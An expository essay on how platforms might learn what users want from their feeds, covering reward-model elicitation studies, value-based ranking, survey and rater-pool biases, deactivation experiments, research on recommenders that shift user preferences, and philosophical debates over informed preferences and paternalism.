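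The interview ends in a document that a language model uses to score posts. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use the conversation itself. In their method, a language model learns one person's standard from a few examples and a discussion of her reasons:

1. A program sorts many examples of behaviour into groups of similar ones and picks a typical example from each.
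2. The person judges each example and explains her judgement, for instance why a simulated robot is or is not behaving respectfully.
3. The language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she might consider.
4. She says whether these features matter to her. If the discussion has changed her mind, she goes back and judges the examples again.
5. The model predicts her judgement of new examples, and she judges the one it is least sure about. Its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|, where p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q the probability it gives to "disrespectful".
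6. To judge anything else, the model reads the whole conversation along with the new example and picks the more probable label.

Nobody fits any weights in this process. The person's reward model is an ordinary language model with her conversation in front of it.

Blair and colleagues tested the method with 30 people from one university. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent collecting apples on a small grid was respectful to the others. The model's predictions matched 68% of their later judgements, after adjusting for how common each label was. A version given the same kind of examples and explanations but no discussion matched 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the figures were 65% and 53%. These gains of 9 and 12 percentage points appear in the paper's abstract as "9–12%". The second gain is uncertain because the sample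 was small, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points.

Explanations without discussion helped surprisingly little, since guessing would score about 50%. Part of the gain from discussion may be circular, though. People labelled the test examples after the discussion, and the model's suggestions had led some of them to revise what they meant by respect. Only the version with the discussion had a record of those changes.

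An alternative to the dialogue is to collect more plain answers. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels scored 59% on respect and 79% on the driving dilemmas, where the dialogue scored 65%. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels about driving would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took eighteen. The driving task was easier for the network because it received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, and most people cared about the same few things, such as the number of deaths and whether anyone had broken the law. Judgements of respect could depend on the order of events, such as whether the agent picked up rubbish before taking apples.

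If a platform already measures what users care about, it may learn faster from ordinary comparisons. A dialogue is more useful when the platform doesn't know what to measure. To apply the method to feeds, engineers would also have to use the model's probabilities and not just its final labels, because if two feeds are both labeled "good", the labels don't show which is better. Having a language model read every candidate feed could be expensive, and Blair and colleagues warn that repeated queries can cost too much even in training.

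### Setting weights on named values

A quicker approach is to give people a list of values and let them turn each one up or down. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X, which come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

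score = Σ (weight on a value × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose Nora sets the weight for caring to 1, for power to −0.5 and for everything else to 0. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser scores 5 for caring and 0 for power, so it gets 5 points. A politician's boast scores 2 for caring and 6 for power, so it gets 2 − 3 = −1.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two rankings of posts from their own X feeds. One was X's ranking, and the other began with posts that expressed a value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for not upsetting other people, which is no better than guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight were later able to recognise their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than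 one.

These experiments show that people can often see the effect of their settings, especially when they change only one, but not that they prefer the result. Nora, for example, could easily recognise a feed full of tradition and still find it dull.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered a longer list in *Alexandria*. They began with 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of Reddit communities, and cut them to 78 by removing values that overlapped or that a model could not detect in a single post. In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library of 78 to the list from a single source. The researchers then had 257 people rank their X feeds for ten minutes, some with the full library and some with one of the six lists.

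The weight people gave a value depended on which other values were on the list. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a short list and 0.07 among those with all 78 values. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replaced it with narrower values such as tolerance or compassion. If so, people with the short list were using "equality" to express a general sympathy because it was the closest word available. A longer list may capture what people want more precisely, but it also takes longer to read, and some participants who had all 19 of Schwartz's sliders complained that there were too many options.

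### When a stated value predicts the wrong feed

People may hold a value without wanting to read about it. A nurse may care most about other people, for example, and still want her feed to be about football. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the weights that 47 people set on all 19 sliders with their answers to a standard questionnaire about personal values. The average correlation was 0.39, so people's values accounted for only about 15% of the variation in their settings.

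Choosing a value can also add posts that the user didn't expect. One user of Alexandria chose some values, saw a lot of politics, and then had to work out which value had caused it. The user may have reported every value accurately, since many posts on X that express a worthy principle are also political.

Simple weights cannot express conditional preferences either. Nora may want caring and concern for public safety in posts about politics but not in posts about films. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their sliders do not allow this. Some of what people want is also not a property of any single post, which is why Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out "Diversity of Content".

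The values a user names are therefore more useful for generating a feed than for judging it. A platform could use Nora's weights to build a feed, show it beside her current one without labels, and ask which she would choose for the next month. If she keeps rejecting feeds that match her stated values, the platform should train the reward model on her choices between feeds and use the weights as a first guess.

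### Errors that come from asking

#### Answers that make a good impression

Nora may choose the feed that would look best to someone else. Survey researchers commonly reduce this problem by letting people answer in private, and an on-screen form at least avoids a human interviewer. A platform could also avoid pairs in which one feed is obviously more respectable. To learn how much Nora likes celebrity gossip, it could pair gossip with football instead of science.

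Nobody seems to have tested whether these precautions improve comparisons of feeds. The film forecasts are a little reassuring, because earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens members' expectations were, on average, neither higher nor lower than their later ratings. But a person who wants to seem cultured can overstate both her expectation and her rating, and the two will still agree.

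#### Order

Popowski and colleagues put the feeds in random order so that any habit of favouring the first or left-hand feed would cancel out. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did the same and also removed the labels. The habit can still add noise to each person's answers.

The order of steps is harder to randomise when they build on one another. In Popowski and colleagues' study, participants always wrote their plain description first, because an interview would have changed what they wrote. The structured manual group controlled for this fixed order, since its members also made a second attempt. Participants also rated forty individual posts before they compared the feeds, which may have led them to judge each feed by adding up its posts. A platform could check this by having half its raters compare the feeds first.

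#### Fatigue

Most people will not answer a question that looks like work. MovieLens users left 98.8% of three million prompts unanswered. People who do start may stop reading carefully before they finish. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests how well AI agents help users work out what they want. It limits the agents to 20 clarifying questions because earlier research suggests that people drop out of longer exchanges.

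The best-tested remedy is to spread small questions over time. Participants in the *Compass* trial made many more revisions when questions appeared as they browsed, and they did not find the system harder to use. They could also make the questions less frequent. The trial had only 15 participants, and it lasted just ten days, so the prompts may become tiresome with longer use. Small questions also suit judgements of single videos better than comparisons of whole feeds. For whole-feed comparisons, a platform will probably have to ask rarely and accept that each answer takes several minutes.

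#### An interviewer that leads the user

In Popowski and colleagues' study, participants often repeated the interviewer's examples, and some copied and pasted them. The examples saved effort and helped people think of things they would have missed. But people also answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the ranking then treated those answers as real requirements. In Blair and colleagues' first study, five of the 21 participants reconsidered their idea of respect after the model suggested other ways to define it.

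An interviewer cannot avoid this by asking only open questions, because people form some preferences only when they see the options. *Beyond expert users* starts from the same view and finds that leading language models still do badly at helping people form preferences, even with simulated users who never forget or change their minds. The practical aim is to keep a passing suggestion from becoming a firm rule.

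After their first study, Popowski and colleagues had participants rate the importance of each answer and told the interviewer not to get too specific. The interview feed's lead over the plain description grew from 2 points to 19. That is encouraging, but they changed several things at once and recruited new people, so we can't tell how much either remedy helped. A better test would randomly vary the interviewer's examples. If people who see "cardiology" in a question about medical news tend to ask for cardiology, the interviewer is supplying the preference. The platform could then repeat the comparison a few days later, without the interviewer, and see whether those people still choose the feed with more cardiology.

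## When users do not know what is good for them

Suppose Nora has seen a summary of her month, thought about it for fifteen minutes and chosen between two feeds in good faith. Her answer is about as considered as a platform can hope for, but she may still have picked the feed that is worse for her. She may never have tried the other feed, or may misjudge how it will make her feel. Its effects may be too slow or too slight for her to notice. Or the feed she already uses may have shaped the preferences she answers with. Any of this can happen even when she is calm and not tempted, and only has to point at a feed instead of putting her wishes into words.

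### A month without Facebook

People who use Facebook every day can usually only guess what a month without it would be like. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which one group deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with the control group, they spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also reported higher well-being, knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

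After four weeks off Facebook, the treatment group used it much less than the control group did and put a lower money value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures of Facebook's value to people may be too high, because they rely on people who have not tried doing without it. A comparison of two feeds has the same weakness if the user knows only one of them.

However, four weeks away could have lowered people's valuations by breaking a habit or changing their tastes rather than by correcting a mistake, in which case Facebook really was worth more to them before. The experiment also compared using Facebook with not using it, so it does not show that people misjudge one ranking of posts against another. Whether they were better off overall depends on how much following the news matters to them.

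### Misjudging one's own feelings

In a 2014 experiment cited by Allcott and colleagues, the psychologists Sagioglou and Greitemeyer had some of their 263 participants browse Facebook for twenty minutes. Those participants ended up in a worse mood than people in the control conditions. In a further study, people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse. Inexperience can't explain the error, because they had already used the site a lot.

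Forecasts also depend on how people feel when they make them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. The time of delivery did not change this effect. Nora may similarly choose a different feed for next month on a lonely evening than on a busy morning.

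A summary of Nora's use could also mislead her. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about when they judge how satisfied they are with their lives. If the summary shows that Nora spent five hours on quarrels, she may exaggerate how much they matter to her month and overlook how much she would miss the rest of the feed.

Some forecasts are more accurate than this. MovieLens members predicted their own film ratings better than the site did, though it is easier to predict how much you will like a film than how you will feel about a month of using a feed.

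### Effects too slow or too slight to notice

Two larger experiments before the 2020 American election found slight effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who deactivated an account for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. The longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram.

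If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.060 SD means that a randomly chosen person from the group that stayed off Facebook would score better than a randomly chosen control about 51.7% of the time. An experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. Nora has only her own moods to go by, which also depend on her work, her health and the weather. Some people may have benefited much more than the average and others not at all, but she can't tell from the average which kind she is.

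The philosopher Peter Railton explains why people learn what is good for them in some matters and not in others. His example, from a 1986 essay reprinted in Railton (2003), *Facts, Values, and Norms*, is a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and he craves milk, which makes him feel worse. By chance he buys some 7-Up because it reminds him of home, and by the next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way, though he may never understand why.

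Lonnie can learn because he feels the result within hours. Railton says that this sort of learning becomes less reliable as the link between a person's actions and feelings becomes less direct. He also says that people can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most basic interests. If a feed makes Nora slightly more anxious over two years, she won't be able to tell that the feed is the cause, even if she tries two feeds for two weeks each.

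### Preferences that the feed itself has formed

A ranking system can also get better scores by changing what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender that optimizes for long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more posts match them. Such a recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting users towards the easier preferences, even if its designers did not intend this.

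In their simulation, a user's preferences are a list of numbers, u, and each post is a list of the same length, x. The value of a post to the user is u · x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each step works as follows.

1. The recommender shows the user a list of posts.
2. She picks one, and is more likely to pick a post with a high value under her current preferences.
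3. The list changes her expectations about what she will see in future.
4. Her preferences move towards ones that would be more rewarding if those expectations are right. Her wish to do well by her current preferences slows this movement down.

The last step adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. For example, someone who expects to see only football has a reason to become interested in it.

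The simulated users all began with similar preferences. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two other ranges of preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. A recommender trained to plan ahead pushed most users into one of these ranges. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree.

#### A penalty for changing people

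As a safeguard, Carroll and colleagues propose scoring each recommendation under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, her initial ones, and those she would have developed if the recommender had shown her random posts. They call the change under random posts her "natural" preference shift, and use it to approximate how her preferences would have changed without a recommender.

Suppose Nora starts with a preference of 1 for local news and 0.2 for quarrels. A feed of quarrels would change these to 0.2 and 1.5, a feed of news would leave them unchanged, and random posts would make them 0.8 and 0.4. On engagement alone, quarrels score 1.5 and news scores 1, so the recommender shows her quarrels. With the safeguard, quarrels score 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.1 and news scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, so it shows her news.

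The table gives the results of the simulation, averaged over 1,000 users.

| Preferences used for scoring | Looks one step ahead | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The ones she started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The ones random posts would have given her | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead looked best by the usual measure, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the standards users began with. With the safeguard, the recommendations did better by those standards, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might consider it large. The higher sum is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged the result by the same sum that the training maximized.

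A real platform cannot observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past lists and choices. They then trained recommenders on users simulated by this model. The recommender with the safeguard reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the one without it. The model's estimate of the second figure was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

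The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that a penalty can counter it, but not how strong the incentive is on a real platform, because the researchers built the simulated world to contain it, as they acknowledge. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The deactivation experiment fits the idea, since people became less politically polarized and kept using Facebook less afterward, but it removed all of Facebook rather than just its ranking.

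The baseline is also open to dispute, because a feed of random posts influences people too, and some changes in what people want are welcome. If a post about a birdwatching group gives Nora a new interest that random posts would not have given her, the safeguard counts this against the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders.

A system that planned months ahead would have an incentive to make users easier to please, whether its score came from clicks or from careful comparisons. If Nora has spent a year on a feed full of quarrels and now sincerely prefers it, a reward model fitted to her answers will give quarrelsome feeds higher scores.

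### What a fully informed self would want

Calling Nora's choice a mistake requires some idea of what the right choice would have been. Lonnie is an easy case, because he would agree at once if a doctor told him he was dehydrated. It's harder to say whether Nora was right a year ago, when she would have preferred local news, or is right now, when she prefers quarrels.

Railton defines what is good for a person, A, by reference to A+, a version of her who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about how to reach her ends. What is good for A is whatever satisfies the wants A+ would want A to have if A+ were about to take A's place. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need water himself, but he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. He would also take into account how much Lonnie would dislike them.

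This is a full-information account of a person's good. It lets people be wrong about what is good for them without using someone else's list of worthwhile activities to decide what is. Nora-Plus knows about the birdwatching group and how much Nora would enjoy it, including whether she would hate standing in a wet field at dawn. Philosophers including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt have developed or endorsed such accounts.

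David Enoch asked why anyone's desires should need improving if desires are what make things good for her. He used the example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time. If its reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and there would be nothing to check. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets a person's desires respond to what an option is really like. Someone might clean her palate before trying an ice cream so that she tastes the ice cream and not her toothpaste. Her own liking still determines which flavour is best for her.

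Sobel's answer supports showing Nora how she spent her hours, or letting her try a feed before she judges it, but it doesn't justify overruling what she says afterwards. It also leaves open which improvements to her judgment count. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, long reflection and the removal of biases. If these lead to different answers, the platform has to choose among them, and its choice will partly determine Nora's "informed" preference.

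#### Can one person judge every life?

Fifteen years earlier, the same philosopher had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) that full-information accounts are unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an essay by the blogger gwern, reconstructs the argument. Some things about a life can be learned only by living it, so an informed judge would have to live each of the lives she compares. She could do this in two ways.

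Nora-Plus could live the lives one after another and remember them all. Suppose she has to compare growing up on a feed full of arguments with growing up without social media. If she grows up on the feed first, she will remember it during her second childhood, so she will not experience the childhood of someone who has never seen a feed.

She could instead forget each life before she starts the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she may have judged the lives differently from within each one, and she would have no way to tell which judgement to trust.

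The essay replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs, which no ethical theory can provide, and that a judge who is usually right would be good enough for most purposes. One of the essay's readers added that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may not be comparable.

Norlin's (1995) review sets out Connie Rosati's objections, which concern the adviser's character. To understand every option, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser must feel what the friends feel, and may therefore want her to be gentler. But if she lacks that empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of himself would pick.

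Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. To appreciate fully both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that her objections apply only to *full* information. Rosati might accept an account based on what a person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information account against Rosati by counting a person's ideals about what to become among that person's present motives.

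The modest version is more useful to a platform, which can give Nora more information, time and experience than she has now but can't change her upbringing. The harder objections apply most strongly where a feed changes what kind of person someone becomes, as it may for a teenager who uses it for years.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a person's well-being depends on how she feels about her life while she is living it, and that her preference between two lives does not determine which is better for her. If so, a platform should ask people on each feed how things are going and compare their ratings, instead of asking them to choose between feeds. But ratings bring back the problem that people who feel the same may give different numbers, and a feed that lowered people's expectations would get high ratings.

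### Whether there is a preference to find

All these philosophers assume that Nora has some preference, or would have one if she knew more. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They criticise what they call preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, this method relies on the idea of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists.

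Their main example is a cafeteria customer named Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit his health. If those facts don't settle how to weigh enjoyment against health, SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever item is more prominent, as Joe does.

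People can also disagree with themselves without either answer being wrong. In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for a mug's value to depend on whether the student already owns it, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

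Reflection can produce consistency in such cases without uncovering a preference that was there all along. The statistician Leonard Savage once preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these choices violated his own theory of rational choice. He reconsidered the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets and reversed his second preference. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

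They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity, because nobody prefers the higher price. Feeds have a few cases like this, such as a link to a shop that takes people's money and sends nothing. But Nora's choice between news and quarrels is more like the choice between fruit and cake, where neither option is plainly a mistake.

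The criticism applies to reward models because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed score for every feed. Suppose Nora always picks the feed on the left. If the platform swaps the sides at random, the two feeds will get equal scores. These scores are a sensible summary of her answers, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that she is truly indifferent. Infante and colleagues don't object to tidying inconsistent data to fit a useful model, as long as nobody claims that the result is what the person really wanted.

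*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which is roughly coherence among a person's attitudes, rather than on flawless reasoning inside her. On this view, a platform can point out that Nora's choice of feed conflicts with something else she cares about and let her decide which to revise. This works for many of the errors above, but it may not settle a choice when all of her attitudes already fit together.

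### Correcting users without overruling them

Each remedy for these errors is open to the charge of paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate gentle steering, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues point out that this argument relies heavily on calling people's choices mistakes. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate can't say the child is mistaken, because the chocolate really is delicious. A platform that hides quarrels from a user who enjoys them is in a similar position, though its users are usually adults.

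#### Trying both feeds for weeks

A long trial of each feed directly addresses users' inexperience. Four weeks away from Facebook was enough to change how much people valued it. A trial helps less with effects that take years to appear, and it can worsen the problem of feeds shaping users' preferences, because people may come to like whichever feed they used last.

A platform can check for this by randomizing the order in which people use the feeds. Suppose 65% of the people who used feed A last prefer A, and 65% of those who used feed B last prefer B. The votes split evenly overall, as they would if people were indifferent, even though most people chose the feed they were used to. More such votes would not show which feed is better for them.

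Making users spend weeks with a feed they would not have picked is paternalistic. The best reply is that they can agree to it beforehand, leave when they like and make the final choice themselves. However, if the people who dislike a feed leave early, the remaining votes will make it look better than it is, so the platform should count leaving as an answer.

#### Measuring later regret or well-being

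A platform can also check how people are doing long after they make a choice. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for using such delayed measures to train language models. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, which rewards answers that please. The benefits of good advice may appear only days or weeks later, as progress towards a goal or less regret. Tested psychological questionnaires already exist for several of these outcomes.

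Anderson and colleagues explain that such measures are hard to train on because someone has to follow people up, the results are few and noisy, and it is difficult to tell which of many earlier answers caused them. Training therefore tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. If changing a feed's ranking has a tenth of the effect of leaving Facebook, detecting it takes a hundred times as many people, or about 440,000 in each group. A large platform could run a few such tests a year to compare whole rankings, but it could not learn the value of individual posts this way.

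Of these remedies, delayed measures work best for slow effects, because a large experiment can detect changes that no single user could notice. They work less well when the feed has shaped users' preferences, because users whose tastes have changed may have no regrets to report.

Here the platform is paternalistic in choosing how to measure what is good for users. People who left Facebook were happier but less well informed, and Nora may think that knowing the news is worth a slightly lower mood. If the platform maximizes mood, it overrules her on a question of values rather than fact. It can address this objection by asking her which outcomes she cares about and judging the feed by those.

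#### Adding expert judgement

Experts can know things that neither reflection nor a month's trial would reveal, as a doctor does about dehydration. They are most useful for slow effects and for dangers that people hope never to experience. But they usually know about average effects, and the same argument in a feed can distract Nora but give Omar, the debating coach, useful practice. Thoma (2020) counts humility about what outsiders can know of someone's interests as an advantage of the traditional reliance on people's own preferences.

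The charge of paternalism is strongest here, since experts could replace the user's idea of a good life with their own. The best reply draws on the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish pushing from persuading in their criticism of nudges. A platform can tell Nora what researchers have found about late-night scrolling before she compares the feeds, and then count whatever answer she gives. Experts would overrule users only where nobody seriously disputes the harm, as with the fraudulent shop.

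#### Leaving the choice to the user

Finally, a platform can offer several feeds and let people switch. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. Offering a choice of feeds avoids having to find a true preference, and it lets people learn as Lonnie did. Railton expects individuals to be better judges of their own interests than third parties, other things being equal. But being able to switch doesn't protect people from effects they can't notice.

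Thaler and Sunstein would say that even this is paternalistic. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and an app has to show something to people who never open the settings. The platform can reduce its influence by asking new users to choose and shuffling the order of the options. It still needs a default for those who don't choose, and considered comparisons by people who have tried several feeds are a better basis for that default than clicks.

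These remedies can conflict. Suppose most people who have spent a month with each of two feeds choose the one with more quarrels, and a large experiment then finds that this feed makes them sleep slightly worse. The platform could remove the feed, but it can tell users everything it knows about the tradeoff, so it should show them the result and ask again. If they still choose that feed, they have decided, as adults often do, that the arguments are worth some lost sleep.

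## Whose comparisons are counted

Only some users will answer a platform's questions, but the reward model will use their answers to rank everyone's feed. The ranking therefore depends on who answers and on how the platform combines their answers when they disagree.

### Facebook's paid panel

Facebook began paying people to judge their own feeds in the summer of 2014. *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*, in which Beck summarises an article by the journalist Steven Levy, reports that this Feed Quality Panel started with 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, and had grown to about 600 across the United States by early 2015. Members spent four hours a day at a desktop computer, scrolling through their News Feeds and clicking, liking and commenting. They answered eight questions about each story and wrote a paragraph explaining how they felt about it. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief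 product officer, said that "you can only get so far by looking at online behaviors".

Accounts of the panel's early size differ. Slate, as quoted by Lifehacker, described several hundred people in Knoxville who came to an office every day. MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reports that Facebook added raters abroad in late summer 2015. By February 2016 the panel had over a thousand members, according to Facebook engineers Zhang and Chen in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*. Facebook was also asking tens of thousands of other people each day to rate stories from one to five stars.

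Zhang and Chen called this research on "a representative sample of people". In a subtitle that getAbstract's *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* reproduces, Slate called the panel "anonymous power users". Slate's description sounds more accurate for the paid panel. People who can spend four hours a day on Facebook as a job are probably not typical of its users, and a panel in one American city can't show what people in Brazil want to see. The small number of raters matters less, because a random sample of a thousand users would estimate the share who prefer feed A to within about 3 percentage points, whether the site had a million users or a billion.

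### A patent for a representative pool

Facebook's patent *Content relevance in a social networking system using population-representative human rater pool*, by Scissors, Backstrom and colleagues, describes a way to make such a panel resemble the user base. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Each candidate gets two batches of thirty posts a day from her own feed. She uses each post as she normally would, then rates from 1 to 5 how much she cares about the person in it, how much the content interests her, how much impact it had and how much she wants to see it. She also writes down her reasons.
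2. After a break, she puts posts from both batches in order, starting with the one she would keep if she could see only one.
3. In a "bake off", she sees pairs of posts that she has already rated and picks the one she would rather interact with.
4. The system gives her a consistency score, which is a weighted sum of several checks. They include whether her choices in the bake off match her ratings, whether her reasons fit her numbers, and whether she rates the same person similarly from one day to the next. The company keeps candidates who score above a threshold, such as 0.8.
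5. The system compares the pool of raters with the user base on age, gender, time spent on the site, number of likes, and how much of the content on their profiles comes from friends instead of pages. If the raters' average age is 26 and the users' is 25, the pool scores 0.96 for age. A weighted sum of these scores measures how representative the pool is.
6. The company adds or removes raters and measures again, until the pool passes a second threshold, such as 0.9.
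7. The raters judge feeds from two versions of the ranking model, and the company keeps the version with the higher average rating.

This design uses pairwise comparisons only to check the raters, whose ratings then decide which ranking wins. But a platform could select raters in the same way for comparisons of whole feeds. Matching raters on behaviour as well as demographics is sensible, because a pool with the right ages and genders could still consist entirely of people who are on Facebook all day.

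However, a pool can match the users on average without resembling them. If half the users are 15 and half are 35, a pool in which everyone is 26 scores 0.96 for age, even though no user is close to that age. The patent also allows for comparing the spread of ages, which would reveal the difference. A weighted sum can also hide a large mismatch. With equal weights on the five factors, a pool that matches perfectly on four of them but spends 50% more time on the site scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, and passes.

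The patent also suggests deleting raters who are unlike the average user. Suppose half the users spend 20 minutes a day on the site and half spend three hours. The average is 100 minutes, so deleting everyone far from it would remove both groups. A representative pool needs to have the same proportion of unusual people as the site does.

The consistency checks are meant to catch careless raters, but they can also penalize people who have reconsidered. If Nora rates a quarrel 4 and a news report 3 in the morning, then thinks it over and picks the news report in the bake-off, her consistency score falls. A platform that wants reflective preferences should look into such reversals before dropping the people who make them.

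### Recruiting people, getting answers and getting careful ones

A pool can match the user base on every measured factor and still misrepresent it, for reasons that arise at different stages and need different remedies.

#### Who can be recruited

Coverage error arises when some users have no chance of becoming raters. Facebook's desktop panel, for example, could not observe anyone using a phone. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues left out people outside the United States, teenagers, occasional users and anyone who only read Twitter on a phone. Epstein and colleagues also studied only Americans, Kim and colleagues only young adults, and Blair and colleagues only people from one university. None of these studies shows whether users in Indonesia or users in their seventies would want the same changes to their feeds.

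The timing of a survey can also distort the sample. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) points out that companies show surveys inside their products, often after a user takes a particular action. If an app shows a survey on one visit in a thousand, a person who opens the app twenty times a day is twenty times as likely to see the survey as someone who opens it once. To give everyone the same chance, the platform has to pick people first and then wait for them to visit.

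Letting people volunteer is riskier still. David Rand, who studies crowd ratings of news sources, told MIT Sloan that platforms must recruit raters at random, because a system in which users rate whatever they like can "be easily gamed". For example, a political campaign could ask its supporters to choose whichever feed contains its posts.

#### Who answers

Most people who see a survey ignore it. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for surveys by mail. A low response rate matters mainly because the people who answer usually aren't a random subset of those asked, which causes nonresponse bias. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used the logs of a customer chat service to predict what ratings customers would have given when they left none. The predictions suggested that these customers had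 had worse experiences than those who left a rating.

#### Who answers attentively

Some people click without reading, and if they are more common in one group, that group loses influence. Suppose 40% of light users prefer feed A, but light users answer at random four times in ten. The recorded share preferring A is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% = 44%, so their preference for feed B looks weaker than it is. If heavy users read everything carefully, their preferences will be recorded accurately.

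Deleting careless answers restores the 40% but leaves fewer light users in the pool. The platform therefore has to remove careless answers first and then give more weight to the remaining light users. This works only if attentive light users want the same things as inattentive ones.

### Heavy users and everyone else

Feed preferences vary with how much people use social media. In a 2026 YouGov poll (*Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*), 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. A panel of people who spend four hours a day on Facebook might therefore choose a kind of feed that most other people would not.

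Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. If so, the poll is an example of a feed shaping the preferences users judge it by. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may simply use them more.

Age is another possible explanation. In an earlier YouGov survey, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Heavy social media users also tend to be younger, according to other YouGov data. Matching raters to users by age would therefore remove some of the difference in usage too, though the published figures don't show how much.

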